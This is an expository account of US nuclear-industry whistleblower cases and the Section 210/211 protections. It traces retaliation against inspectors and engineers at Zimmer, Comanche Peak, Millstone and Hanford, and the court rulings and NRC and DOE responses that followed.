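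This time the investigators found violations of twelve of the eighteen criteria in Appendix B, and Keppler called the plant's quality assurance programme "totally out of control". In November 1981 the NRC proposed a $200,000 fine for the breakdown of the programme, false records, and the harassment and intimidation of inspectors. The utility paid it the following February.

Construction continued. In May 1981 GAP had asked the NRC to suspend it, but the agency replied that the request contained no new information and that the plant was 95 per cent complete. The NRC relied instead on the utility's promises to enlarge its quality assurance staff, separate inspection from construction and check the finished work.

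Those checks turned up so many defects that on 12 November 1982 the commissioners stopped all safety-related construction. The NRC's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982) listed about 2,400 feet of small pipe with questionable heat treatment and electrical cables that were too close together. Welders might also have used carbon steel rod in stainless steel pipes that carry the reactor's cooling water. The utility had recorded some 4,200 nonconformances and decided what to do about only 800. About 100 welders had to requalify. Crews were redoing roughly 70 per cent of the structural welds, but they had started before anyone knew which welds and beams were bad, so they risked welding over unacceptable steel.

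According to Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*, the NRC had never before halted a project so close to completion, and some of the steel was scrap that people on the site had arbitrarily upgraded. The NRC ordered the utility to hire consultants, who interviewed about 100 people and found that managers had insisted on spending as little time and money as possible on quality assurance. The company's president had no accurate picture of the problems until 1981. The consultants also faulted the NRC for weak follow-up that had led the utility to think its work was satisfactory.

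The owners abandoned the nuclear project in January 1984 and later converted the plant to burn coal. Applegate had been right about the welds and the pressure on inspectors. The law's main remedy, reinstatement, was of little use to him because he was a detective whose assignment had ended before he went to the regulator.

### Comanche Peak and the firing of Charles Atchison

Charles Atchison inspected welds for Brown & Root, the main contractor at Comanche Peak. He checked pipe-whip restraints, steel frames that stop a broken pipe from thrashing. Three reports in the spring of 1982 brought him into conflict with his managers.

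In March Atchison reported defects in welds near the ones he was responsible for. His supervisor told him that C. Thomas Brandt, the manager above them, thought Atchison was going beyond his job. A later inspection confirmed some of the defects. The same month a construction supervisor asked Atchison to look at some restraints that crews had not yet installed, and a team of four began to map the flaws. Brandt thought the number of flaws was impossibly high, took Atchison off the team and had the work done again. He still thought the number was too high, but it later emerged that he had told the team to use the wrong standard.

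Atchison's third report, in April, alleged that some of the plant owner's inspectors were not properly qualified. He left it on a supervisor's desk with a note. His managers said they took the note as an attempt to bargain over a promotion. On 12 April Brandt wrote that Brown & Root no longer needed Atchison because he refused "to limit his scope of responsibility", and another manager fired him.

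Atchison complained to the Labor Department under Section 210. The administrative law judge found that he had lied on his job application, had falsified documents and could not be believed without independent evidence. She still ruled for him, because he had filed his reports in good faith and Brown & Root's reasons for firing him were pretexts. The Secretary of Labor upheld back pay and legal fees but refused reinstatement, because Atchison had falsified his educational qualifications for a critical job. The result fits the purpose of the law, under which a complaint depends on the employer's motive.

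Brown & Root appealed, and on 10 December 1984 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set the award aside. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan*, Judge E. Grady Jolly held that the law did not protect an employee who had no contact with "a competent organ of government". Jolly thought the catch-all phrase in the 1978 list, "any other action", covered only something like a formal proceeding. He noted that Congress had expressly protected complaints to mine operators in the mine safety law a year earlier, but had left such words out of the nuclear law. He also worried that if every safety-related act by an inspector was protected, as the Secretary's reading implied, an engineer could claim protection for any disagreement about a plant's design.

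Atchison's lawyer had argued that Brown & Root fired him for threatening to go to the NRC. That argument had a better chance under Jolly's rule, but there was no evidence that the managers involved knew of the threat.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had already ruled the other way in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984). The court reasoned that inspectors take part in an NRC proceeding "in a real sense" whenever they inspect, because their job is to enforce NRC rules, and that an employer could not fire them for doing that job too well. The Second Circuit had also applied the law to internal reports, though neither side in that case disputed this.

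Kansas Gas & Electric quickly invoked Jolly's ruling in its own case. The Secretary had found that the utility retaliated against James Wells, a quality assurance inspector at its Wolf Creek plant, and the NRC was seeking a fine. Three days after the ruling, Koester, the utility's vice-president for nuclear matters, sent the NRC a copy and asked it to drop or suspend the penalty. The attempt to extend the ruling to Kansas failed when Judge James Barrett and his colleagues on the Tenth Circuit upheld the Secretary's decision in favour of Wells in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985).

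Appendix B required inspectors to report defects internally. Under the *Brown & Root* rule, inspectors in three states had no federal protection for doing so unless they also went to the government. According to the Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2015), the Secretary accepted the ruling within the Fifth Circuit for cases that arose before the 1992 amendment ended the dispute.

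Atchison had trouble at his next job as well. He told the Texas Observer (1983) that on the day a Fort Worth newspaper covered his testimony about Comanche Peak, someone telexed the article to his new site. Almost everybody there had read it, he said, and his managers spent the morning in meetings.

### The Comanche Peak hearings

Before the NRC could license a plant, members of the public could ask to take part in hearings held by a licensing board, a panel of judges inside the agency. At Comanche Peak, a local group called Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE) did so and found witnesses among the workers.

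Henry and Darlene Stiner told the NRC about defective welds and asked to remain anonymous. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that NRC investigators drove up to their house in a marked government car just as Darlene, who still worked at the plant, arrived home with several co-workers. The investigators turned down Henry's offer to show them the welds. When Darlene offered instead, they told her she might be fired. Unhappy with the outcome of the investigation, the couple agreed to testify for CASE.

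The hearings also revived older allegations. In 1979 a welder named Butler had reported bad welds that he feared could let radioactive water leak from the plant's spent fuel storage area. The NRC's regional office confirmed many of his charges but found no "safety violations", and the matter lapsed. Five years later, another worker's testimony reminded CASE of Butler's allegations. The Texas Observer (1984) reported that in September 1984 Peter Bloch, the board's chairman, ordered the NRC to reopen the investigation.

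By then the board had decided the utility had not shown that it corrected design defects promptly. The utility spent the next few years reinspecting the plant, rechecking its design and reworking what did not pass. The NRC did not license the first reactor until 1990.

Other workers also said they had been punished for speaking up. In June 1982, two months after his own dismissal, Atchison told the NRC by telephone that Brown & Root had fired another inspector, David Stinson, for trying to report badly installed anchor bolts. Stinson filed a complaint with the Labor Department, according to the NRC's *Investigation of Alleged B&R Termination in Violation of Section 210* (1982). William Dunham, a protective coatings inspector, also filed one. A former worker, Joseph Macktal, signed a settlement that barred him from volunteering testimony about the plant's safety, according to Prevention of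 Corporate Liability's *Labor Secretary Rejects Settlement Requiring Whistleblowers to Keep Mum* (1993).

### South Texas, Midland, Diablo Canyon and Catawba

The South Texas case looks much like the one at Zimmer. Altman and colleagues call it "Case D", but the dates and events identify it as South Texas. Brown & Root was again the contractor. Inspectors alleged that construction staff threatened them, that they had to rush or skip inspections, and that records were falsified. Between July 1977 and November 1979, the NRC looked into ten allegations and substantiated those of harassment. After a longer investigation that included more than 100 interviews, it substantiated 19 of 31 allegations, and in April 1980 it ordered the utility to show why safety-related work should continue.

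The investigators found problems with concrete, welding and the soil packed under the foundations. They also cited a January 1980 lecture in which the contractor's quality assurance manager stressed that supervisors could question and reverse an inspector's decisions. The utility had no quality assurance inspectors of its own on the site until that year. It replaced Brown & Root in 1981, and safety-related work resumed in autumn 1982. Altman and colleagues do not name the inspectors or say what happened to them.

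The worst defect at the Midland plant in Michigan came to light without a whistleblower. In 1978, surveyors found that the building for the emergency diesel generators was sinking into badly compacted soil. The utility and its main contractor both had nuclear experience, which Altman and colleagues otherwise considered the best safeguard. Cook, a vice-president of the utility, still set out plans to finish the plant in his *Testimony of James W. Cook on Quality Assurance*, but the company abandoned it in 1984.

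Diablo Canyon in California fits the pattern least well. Pacific Gas & Electric sent its earthquake consultant a sketch without saying which of the plant's two mirror-image reactors it showed. The consultant returned the results under the wrong reactor's name, and the utility's engineers reversed them to fit the other reactor, leaving the figures wrong for both. The utility found the mistake itself in September 1981, days after receiving a licence to load fuel, and told the NRC. The NRC suspended the licence in November, after further checks found more errors.

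Workers took hundreds of allegations about Diablo Canyon to the NRC in 1983 and 1984. Lockert, an inspector at the plant, brought a retaliation case and lost in the Ninth Circuit in 1989. The Department of Labor's digest lists the case under reasonable decisions to discharge.

At Duke Power's Catawba plant in South Carolina, NRC investigators found that inspectors had been harassed, but none of those interviewed knew of bad work that had gone unreported or unresolved. The digest's 2004 edition notes that the NRC still imposed a fine in 1986, without waiting for the Labor Department to find retaliation. The inspectors had kept reporting defects despite the pressure, but the NRC could hardly count on inspectors elsewhere to do the same.

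### Paperwork, delay and bad welds

Utilities and their supporters argued that many of the alleged defects were in the records, not the plant, and that stopping work over them cost customers a great deal for little gain in safety. The argument has some merit. Altman and colleagues distinguished projects that had built things incorrectly from projects that could not prove they had built them correctly, and said some had both problems. They did not try to assess how much any of the problems reduced a plant's safety. At Diablo Canyon, Commissioner Thomas Roberts agreed that the utility should recheck its design but opposed suspending the licence, because the reactor held no fuel and the company had promised in writing not to load any. When Altman and colleagues studied the plant, the reviews had found no design error that would have prevented a system from performing its function.

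The distinction between defects in records and defects in the plant itself is of limited use. Steel with a missing heat number may be sound, but no one can tell without cutting out a sample. At one of the best-run projects in the study, the builder had to rework and reinspect 12,000 small pipe welds after an NRC inspection, at a time when adequate inspection records were often missing.

Many of the problems the workers reported were real physical defects. The later inspection at Comanche Peak confirmed some of the bad welds Atchison had reported, and most of the structural welds at Zimmer needed rework. These findings do not prove that the welds would have failed. Zimmer never ran as a nuclear plant, so its welds were never tested in nuclear service.

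Delays are costly, which is a better reason to listen to inspectors early than to ignore them. The NRC could have had the welds checked when Applegate came forward, at least a year before it made the utility check them, and the crews would have had less work to undo. The same well-run project went from first concrete to its cold pressure test in 59 months, 35 months faster than the industry average, while its managers told staff to "do it right the first time".

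### How far the law brought the defects out

None of the major defects at these plants became public mainly because of a Section 210 case. At Zimmer, Applegate and the employees supplied the information, and GAP's lawyers kept pursuing it after the NRC had dismissed it. In May 1982 a local group, the Miami Valley Power Project, asked the licensing board to hear eight new complaints about quality assurance. At Comanche Peak, CASE found the witnesses and the plant's licensing board made the NRC look again. Reporters spread the stories, though this did Atchison some harm.

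The law did help some workers. Atchison's complaint forced his managers to explain under oath why they had removed him, and a judge found that their reasons were false. Because the law protected testimony, an employer could not lawfully fire Darlene Stiner for appearing as a witness, even under Jolly's ruling. But many workers still kept their concerns to themselves. When the Tennessee Valley Authority had outsiders interview its Watts Bar workforce in confidence in the mid-1980s, workers raised thousands of concerns.

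Licensing hearings gave workers a public forum that the law did not, where judges and opposing lawyers could question the utility about the defect itself. The hearings ended once a plant had its operating licence, so workers who found problems at a running reactor had to rely on their managers, the NRC or the press.

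## The Millstone crisis of the 1990s

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, whose five nuclear plants in New England included the three reactors of the Millstone station in Waterford, Connecticut. Between 1992 and 1996 he argued, first to his managers, then to the NRC and finally to the press, that the company broke its licence whenever it refuelled Unit 1, the oldest Millstone reactor. He was right about the licence, but the danger of the practice remained in dispute. All three reactors had shut down by the end of March 1996, and none ran again until July 1998.

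### How the company refuelled Unit 1

The company shut Unit 1 down about every 18 months to replace fuel. Fuel rods keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive material inside them is still decaying. This heat is strongest right after shutdown and falls steeply over the following days. Crews move the hot rods into the spent-fuel pool, a tank of water about 40 feet deep, and a cooling system carries the heat away. At Millstone, the pool already held thousands of older rods because the federal government had not opened a permanent storage site for used fuel. Without cooling, the water could boil. If the pool drained, the fuel could melt outside the reactor's containment.

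At older plants with less capable cooling, federal guidelines limited a normal refuelling to moving a third of the core into the pool. Moving the whole core was an emergency procedure, and the company had to wait 250 hours after shutdown before starting it. Time reported in its March 1996 cover story that Northeast moved the whole core routinely, sometimes after only 65 hours, a figure Galatis had found in the plant's operating logs. Galatis put the resulting heat load at 23 million BTU (British thermal units), but the company had analysed the pool for only 8 million.

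Northeast also had to show the NRC that it could still cool the pool if the most important cooling system failed. According to Time, the company had instead analysed the loss of a much less important system. Running the plant in a way that its safety analysis did not cover was therefore a violation, even without proof that the pool would boil.

The practice saved money by shortening shutdowns. *Time* reported that it cut about two weeks of downtime from each refuelling, and that replacement power cost $500,000 for each day of downtime. The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant* gave higher figures, about $18 million and 30 days, and reported Galatis's estimate that bringing the pool up to standard would cost $5 million to $15 million. Another reason for emptying the reactor, according to the company and the NRC, was that it made the work safer for maintenance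 crews inside.

### Paul Blanch and the company's earlier record

Northeast had once been an industry leader with a respected engineering department, according to *Driving Organizational Change in the Midst of Crisis*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article co-written by a member of a team that had advised the utility's board. By the early 1990s its reputation had changed. Paul Blanch, whom a leading trade journal had recently named engineer of the year, discovered that some of Unit 3's safety instruments did not work properly. Time reported that he then suffered harassment across the company. In some two dozen cases, Millstone employees said the company had fired or demoted them for raising concerns. The NRC fined Northeast over two of these cases, including Blanch's.

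Managers also had warnings from inside the company. In August 1991 a task group reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and their managers. Another internal report that year, by the director of engineering, described managers who tolerated wilful breaches of NRC rules. Neither the reports nor the fines changed much. Blanch later said that Galatis had watched his case and "knew what he was getting into".

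### Two years inside the company

In March 1992 Galatis needed to order a part for the pool's cooling system. To choose it he had to know the heat load, but the figure was missing from the safety report. He took the problem to George Betancourt, a colleague who specialised in spent fuel. Betancourt told him that the company had been moving whole cores since the early 1970s. He agreed that the NRC ought to know and promised his support, but warned that anyone who reported it would be "dogmeat".

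Galatis set out the problem in a memo that June. He added that the rules required the pool's cooling pipes to withstand an earthquake, and that some could not. The company did not act on the memo for three months, until he filed an internal violation notice and Betancourt wrote in support. In 1993, at Galatis's request, managers brought in a consulting firm, Holtec, which agreed that the company had not properly analysed the pool. Holtec later warned that losing the main cooling system could heat the water to 216°F (102°C), enough to boil it.

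Eric DeBarba, the vice-president for nuclear engineering, set up a task force after Galatis threatened in May 1993 to go to the NRC. DeBarba thought the calculations were too pessimistic. The pool had never boiled, he reasoned, and staff would have plenty of time to correct any problem. He also cited a 1977 NRC statement that the company could move a whole core if this was "necessary or desirable for operational considerations".

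A second consulting firm sided with Galatis. The company then hired Jim Partlow, a retired NRC official, who began by questioning Galatis for four hours about his motives and ended up siding with him too. In March 1994 Partlow told the company that it had taken too long to respond and should reward Galatis. The company created another task force and began moving the core in stages, but did not change the cooling system.

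In November 1993, during this dispute, Northeast reorganised its engineering staff and demoted two supervisors who had raised safety issues. The NRC (1999) later released an anonymised analysis of their cases. One had backed a colleague's view that a spent fuel practice at Unit 1 was inconsistent with the licence, and had also raised doubts about a valve that later tests showed to be unreliable. The other had questioned the company's work on valves, heat exchangers and reactor pumps. Both had good performance ratings. The reviewers concluded that protected activity was a contributing factor in the demotions.

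### What the NRC did with the report

Galatis called Ernest Hadley, the lawyer who had represented Blanch, and in April 1994 he reported the matter to the NRC. After waiting for months, he wrote again, listing 16 problems. An NRC investigator contacted him four months later, but also discussed the allegations with Northeast. The agency called this breach of confidentiality inadvertent.

NRC officials had known about the full-core moves since at least 1987. Many plants made such moves, and the agency considered them safe where the cooling system could handle the heat. Two consultants at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, David Lochbaum and Don Prevatte, had already tried to interest the NRC in weaknesses in pool cooling. In 1993 the agency sent a notice to the owners of 35 reactors of similar design, including Millstone Unit 1, but did not require them to act.

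Galatis said that the company retaliated in small ways. Managers lowered his performance rating, sent his personnel file to the company's lawyers and offered to move him out of nuclear work. DeBarba said he knew of no harassment. In July 1995 Betancourt gave evidence to an NRC inspector, Ken Jenison. Less than a week later, he said, a personnel officer told him he was not a "team player" and went through the company's rules on dismissal. The officer called his account slanted. In August DeBarba told Betancourt he was being reassigned.

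Jenison did more for Galatis's case than anyone else at the agency had. He told Northeast's managers that he would oppose any attempt to settle the matter through internal paperwork, and that the company would need a licence amendment before it moved another full core. Northeast applied for one on 28 July, and its plan included the cooling improvements that Galatis had been requesting for three years.

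### The petition, the amendment and the Inspector General

On 21 August 1995 Galatis petitioned the NRC with We the People, a Massachusetts group that supports nuclear whistleblowers. Anyone may petition the agency to act against a licensee. They asked the NRC to refuse the amendment, suspend Unit 1's licence for 60 days and punish Northeast for knowingly violating the licence and making false statements. Newspapers across New England covered the story, and one federal official thought it might be the first time a utility employee had tried to close a plant he helped to run.

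Galatis found new evidence as a result of the publicity. At a citizens' meeting he met Pete Reynolds, a former Millstone mechanic, who described crews racing each other to move fuel and said that heat from the reactor had melted his plastic overshoes. Galatis reasoned that the operating logs would show how fast the crews had worked. In October he went to the company's document room, asked for the microfilm and found the 65-hour entry.

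On 26 October the NRC told the petitioners that their request to block the amendment was outside the scope of the rule they had used. It approved the amendment on 9 November (NRC, 1995). Northeast could move the whole core in a normal refuelling if it waited at least 100 hours, kept the pool no hotter than 140°F (60°C) and had two shutdown cooling systems working. The company had modified the plant so that it could connect either system to the pool. NRC staff checked the company's calculations and found no significant loss of safety margin. The new minimum wait was longer than the 65 hours in the logs but less than half the 250 hours that the company had ignored.

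In late December Leo Norton, the acting Inspector General, whose office investigates the NRC's own conduct, released preliminary findings that Northeast had carried out improper full-core moves for 20 years. He also found that NRC staff at the site and at headquarters knew about the moves but did not realise they were violations. Norton blamed poor training and found no evidence of a conspiracy with the company, but he told Time that the agency had "completely failed".

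Shirley Ann Jackson, who became NRC chairman in July 1995, ordered a check of refuelling practice at all 110 American reactors. By March 1996, when Time magazine put the story on its cover, the NRC had also placed Millstone on its watch list of troubled plants and demanded proof that Unit 1 complied with its licence. Galatis still worked for Northeast. He believed his nuclear career was over, was thinking of entering divinity school and said he would not blow the whistle again.

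### Three reactors shut down

Only Unit 1 shut down for a reason connected with Galatis's concern, and even that shutdown began as a planned refuelling. The dates and reasons in the table come mainly from *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper the NRC's senior staff official wrote for the commissioners. The NRC (1999) announced the clearance of Unit 2.

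| Reactor | Stopped | Immediate reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 November 1995 | Planned refuelling | Never restarted |
| Unit 2 | 20 February 1996 | Debris could have blocked valves in an emergency cooling system | Cleared to restart in April 1999 |
| Unit 3 | 30 March 1996 | Valves meant to seal the containment did not meet NRC requirements | Restarted in July 1998 |

Northeast found the problems at Units 2 and 3 itself, but the NRC then made it much harder to restart those units. It required the company to explain how it had corrected the differences between each plant and its documents. In June 1996 the NRC moved all three reactors to the lowest category of the watch list, and only the commissioners could decide to remove them from that category. In August it ordered an independent check of the technical repairs.

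A second order, on 24 October, concerned the treatment of employees. It followed an NRC team's review of ten years of Millstone complaints, which the NRC (1996) summarised in a press release. The team found that dissent was not tolerated at Millstone and that employees had repeatedly faced retaliation. Managers had already learned of every problem the team identified, often through the company's own studies. The team also criticised the NRC, where some staff had treated allegations as "a necessary burden" that kept them from more important work.

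The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) barred Northeast from restarting any Millstone reactor until it had a plan for handling employees' concerns and preventing retaliation. Northeast also had to hire an outside organisation, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan. The overseers needed free access to the site and had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften the findings first. If a worker would not take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseers had to pass it to the NRC.

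The shutdown cost far more than the delays that Northeast had avoided by refuelling quickly. Early in 1996 the company expected to lose $75 million by June. By 1997 repairs and replacement power were costing it millions of dollars a day, MIT Sloan Management Review reported, and its share price had fallen from $26 to less than $8. In 2000 it agreed to sell the station for $1.3 billion.

The penalties were small beside these losses. In December 1997 the NRC proposed fines of $2.1 million for many violations at Millstone, the largest civil penalty it had ever proposed, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* (1998). In September 1999 the company pleaded guilty to 19 violations of the Atomic Energy Act and six of the Clean Water Act, and agreed to pay $10 million in fines and other compensation. It admitted faking the qualifications of 19 candidates for reactor operators' licences,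 according to Providence Business News' *Northeast Utilities admits violations, promises reforms*. The environmental charges concerned discharges into Long Island Sound, and none of the charges concerned the pool. Plant workers had helped to start this case too, according to Grist, which traced the three-year investigation to complaints from them and from consumer groups.

### What Little Harbor Consultants measured

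Northeast chose Little Harbor Consultants, a firm whose members had experience with employee concerns programmes at other plants. The NRC interviewed the members by telephone and made them certify that they had no financial ties to Northeast. Their contract barred them from other work for Northeast for a year after the order ended, so that they would not be tempted to write favourable reports.

Little Harbor drew up a list of 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. It interviewed 239 workers in June and July 1997 and another 298 in February 1998, choosing them from every department and work group. It asked whether they would raise concerns, whether they trusted the company to handle those concerns properly, and what their workplace was like. The consultants combined the answers with their own investigations and graded each attribute from red (a significant weakness) through three shades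 of yellow to green (world class). An attribute graded red or the lowest yellow was not good enough for restart.

In July 1997 the consultants found that the new employee concerns programme did not follow its own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in it. That summer managers punished two contractors working on motor-operated valves and then had to reverse the decision. The company responded by creating a board of senior managers to check proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation. It also increased the concerns staff from three or four people to about 25.

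In April 1998 Little Harbor rated the company acceptable on all four of its restart criteria. Of the people it had contacted about the employee concerns programme, 88 per cent said they would use the programme again. That figure left out anyone too frightened to use the programme, but the interviews reached a cross-section of the workforce. An internal company document from 1996 had reported that 38 per cent of employees did not trust managers enough to raise concerns willingly. Travers (1999) reported in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* that, by the end of 1998, surveys and interviews indicated that the overwhelming majority were willing to do so.

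Employees took 96 concerns to the company in 1996 and 199 in 1997, when managers were urging them to speak up. Allegations to the NRC hardly changed, going from 71 to 74. The 1997 figure was the highest for any American nuclear plant site, but Callan did not treat this as a sign of failure, because many more concerns were now going to the company than to the regulator. The number going to the NRC fell over the following year.

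The NRC ended the independent oversight in March 1999 (NRC, 1999). Travers, who had succeeded Callan, had recommended this while acknowledging "some fragility" in the new arrangements. Little Harbor itself had remarked on the extraordinary resources the company was devoting to them. The improvement was probably real, but the company made it when the plants could not run otherwise, so it is weak evidence of how the company would have behaved under ordinary conditions.

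### How dangerous the violation was

The NRC gave its technical answer to Galatis's petition in December 1996. It found that Millstone Units 1 and 3, and the company's Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, could safely move all their fuel into their pools. Millstone Unit 2 did not routinely do this. The NRC (1999) repeated these findings in its final reply to the petition. Some of the agency's commissioners thought it had overreacted to Millstone.

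The company therefore had a serious case. Its crews had moved whole cores for about two decades, and the pool had never boiled. If cooling had failed, operators would have had time to act while the large mass of water warmed up, and the NRC considered the chance of the pool draining infinitesimal. The NRC team that condemned the working environment also concluded that the vast majority of employees' concerns had little safety significance, although many pointed to potentially important problems with procedures or quality assurance and a few affected safety.

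But by the time of the 1996 review, Northeast had modified Unit 1's cooling and accepted new limits on temperature and timing. The finding does not establish how safe the earlier fuel moves were, since they took place 65 hours after shutdown and without the modification. The company's own consultants had agreed with Galatis that the analysis of those moves was missing. Lochbaum also disputed the NRC's estimates for a drained pool, which assumed it held no more than a third of a recently discharged core. In 1984 a failed seal at Haddam Neck, another Northeast plant, let 200,000 gallons drain in 20 minutes from a channel next to the fuel pool. A closed gate kept the pool from emptying.

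Galatis's accusation of dishonesty was better supported than his prediction of an accident. In May 1999 the NRC cited Northeast for a violation based partly on wilfully submitting inaccurate or incomplete information about moving fuel at Unit 1. It imposed no fine because it considered that the company had dealt with the underlying cause after the $2.1 million penalty. False information is serious even where the pool is safe, because inspectors see only a sample of a plant's work, as Hubert Miller, the head of the NRC's regional office, noted in Dicus and Miller (1999).

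Galatis's concern also led to a wider search. DeBarba assigned 100 engineers to compare Unit 1 with its requirements, and they listed more than 5,000 items to deal with before restart. Many were probably trivial. Faults in systems for cooling the reactor and sealing its containment stopped Units 2 and 3, and these look at least as important as the one Galatis reported.

### What the law contributed

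The steps that forced Northeast to change did not depend on Section 211. Galatis used a petition procedure open to any member of the public. The Inspector General was examining the NRC's conduct, not Northeast's treatment of its staff. Time's cover brought national attention, though the NRC had already put Millstone on the watch list. When the NRC ordered Northeast to change how it treated employees, it relied on its general licensing powers under the Atomic Energy Act. Northeast could pay a fine for retaliation and carry on, as it had after the Blanch case, but it could not restart its reactors without satisfying the order.

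Enforcement of the retaliation rules came late. In April 1999 the NRC (1999) announced that Northeast had retaliated against three employees in 1993 and 1995, including the two demoted supervisors. It cited the company and a former vice-president and reprimanded four other managers, but again it imposed no fine, because the company had since reformed. An independent team had reached these findings after the Inspector General questioned how NRC staff had handled a group of dismissals in 1996. The team found too little evidence that the dismissals themselves were retaliatory. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), set up by the state legislature, had already complained that confusion between the NRC and the Labor Department was delaying whistleblower cases.

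Betancourt and the NRC's inspectors had known for years that the company moved whole cores, but none of them had seen it as a violation until Galatis looked for the heat load. Fear of punishment therefore did not explain why the practice had lasted so long.

The law may have mattered most by making it harder to dismiss Galatis. He found the 65-hour entry in the company's document room six weeks after he had publicly asked the NRC to suspend the company's licence. Had Northeast fired him in August, he would have lost access to those records. Its managers had already drawn two NRC fines for retaliation, so they had good reason to be careful, and Hadley, who specialised in such cases, could remind them of the risk. Nobody can show that they would otherwise have fired him. Section 211 also shaped the recovery, because the board that reviewed disciplinary action tested each case against the NRC's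 version of the law, 10 CFR 50.7. By then the company had concluded that its supervisors and managers did not know enough about the rule's requirements.

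## Whistleblowers at Hanford and other US nuclear weapons sites

The NRC could keep Millstone's reactors shut until Northeast Utilities changed how it treated its employees. The NRC has no such power over most nuclear weapons sites, where the Energy Department (DOE) is both the owner and the main safety regulator. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), this dual role is unusual among operators of nuclear facilities. DOE delays its own projects when it stops unsafe work, and it often pays the lawyers of contractors who fight whistleblowers' claims.

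The department's Office of Enforcement can fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, but not those working for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the semi-autonomous agency within the department that manages the weapons stockpile. That agency's head decides whether to penalise its contractors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress established outside the department in 1988, can investigate and make recommendations, but it can order the department only to report back.

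Since 1992, the statute that covers workers at Millstone has also covered most contractor employees at these sites, but they have a different regulator. A dispute at Hanford that began in 2010 shows how much the choice of regulator can matter.

### Walter Tamosaitis and the mixing tanks at Hanford

Hanford's reactors made weapons plutonium for more than forty years. The site's underground tanks hold 53 million gallons of highly radioactive waste, and by some estimates a million gallons have leaked into the ground. The Energy Department hired Bechtel National to build a Waste Treatment Plant that would turn the waste into glass. Bechtel subcontracted part of the work to URS Energy & Construction, which employed an engineer named Walter Tamosaitis.

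The plant has to keep the waste well mixed in large tanks before it goes to the furnaces. If heavy particles settle, enough plutonium could collect in one place to start a nuclear chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. The waste also gives off hydrogen, which can build up in a settled layer and explode. Repairs would be very difficult because the design requires some parts of the plant to run for forty years without maintenance.

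Judge Marsha Berzon (2014) described the dispute in *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc*, relying mainly on Tamosaitis's own complaint for the background. He led a study that identified 28 technical problems, and by October 2009 only the mixing problem remained. He wanted until September 2010 to solve it, but Bechtel wanted it closed by June, and missing that date would have put a $6 million fee at risk. When Bechtel announced it would close the issue on time, Tamosaitis took a list of 50 environmental and safety concerns to a meeting. He also emailed consultants, hoping they would object.

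On 2 July 2010 a URS manager took Tamosaitis's badge and phone and told him to leave the site. URS moved him to a basement office elsewhere. He had supervised a $500 million programme, but in his new job nobody reported to him. He said he later lost annual bonuses of $30,000 to $100,000.

Emails from the day before Tamosaitis was removed show that staff at the Energy Department, which was responsible for enforcing safety at the plant, were unhappy that he had spoken up. They wrote that he did not speak for the department and that their message could be used "to accelerate staffing changes". Bechtel's project director forwarded the message to a URS manager with the comment "Walt is killing us." The manager replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day.

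URS accepted that Tamosaitis had engaged in protected activity and had suffered retaliation for it. It argued that Bechtel alone was responsible, because the contract let Bechtel demand the removal of anyone it found "objectionable", and that URS had kept him on its payroll. A district judge agreed with URS in 2012, but in November 2014 the Ninth Circuit sent the claim against URS to trial. Judge Berzon wrote that an employer that knowingly punishes a worker to satisfy a retaliating customer can be liable under Section 211, even if the employer has no ill will toward the worker. Without that rule, each firm in a chain of contractors could blame the one above it.

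Berzon also held that the Constitution gave Tamosaitis a right to a jury trial on his claims for money damages, although the 2005 amendment that lets employees move their cases to federal court after a year does not mention juries. His lawyer told ExchangeMonitor, in *Case of Hanford Whistleblower Tamosaitis Wrongly Dismissed, Court Says* (2014), that no appeals court had confirmed this right under the act before.

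However, the court dismissed the Energy Department from the case because Tamosaitis had sued it too early. He had added it to his Labor Department complaint in December 2010 and sued in November 2011, about five weeks before the required one-year wait ended. The court did not decide whether the Energy Department had done anything wrong.

URS had fired Tamosaitis in 2013 (Type Investigations, 2014). In March 2015, the Ninth Circuit declined to reconsider its ruling (Fletcher, 2015, *Appeals Court Declines to Review Jury Trial Decision in Tamosaitis Case*). The company settled for $4.1 million that August, five years after his removal from the project, so no jury heard the case.

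The mixing problem remained unresolved after Bechtel's deadline. In December 2010 the safety board recommended larger tests of the mixing system. In 2012 the department halted construction of the building that was to contain the tanks because it had not resolved this and other technical problems.

### What the safety board found

Tamosaitis had also taken his case to the board, alleging that managers at Bechtel and the department routinely suppressed or played down serious concerns. In June 2011 the board reported a "failed safety culture" and a "chilled atmosphere" at the plant. It concluded that the department had not recognised the problem and had probably contributed to it.

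The department agreed to improve conditions at the plant and to find out whether other sites had the same problems. In 2012 and 2013 its independent oversight staff, advised by outside experts, used interviews, focus groups and documents to study four construction projects elsewhere and all of the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. Contractors and local department offices also assessed themselves.

The safety board could not impose conditions like those the NRC had set at Millstone, and the department chose how to respond to a report that had criticised it.

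### The Energy Department's own complaint procedure

A contractor employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Labor Department under Section 211 or use the Energy Department's own procedure, Part 708. The Energy Department created Part 708 in March 1992, seven months before Congress extended Section 211 to most of the department's contractors. The procedure covers disclosures about fraud, waste, danger and illegal conduct (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2024). It also protects an employee who refuses dangerous or illegal work, if the employee first asks the contractor to correct the problem.

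The employee must file within 90 days, half the time Section 211 allows. An investigator from the Office of Hearings and Appeals examines the complaint, one of the office's judges holds a hearing, and either side can appeal to the office's director. The burden of proof is the same as under Section 211.

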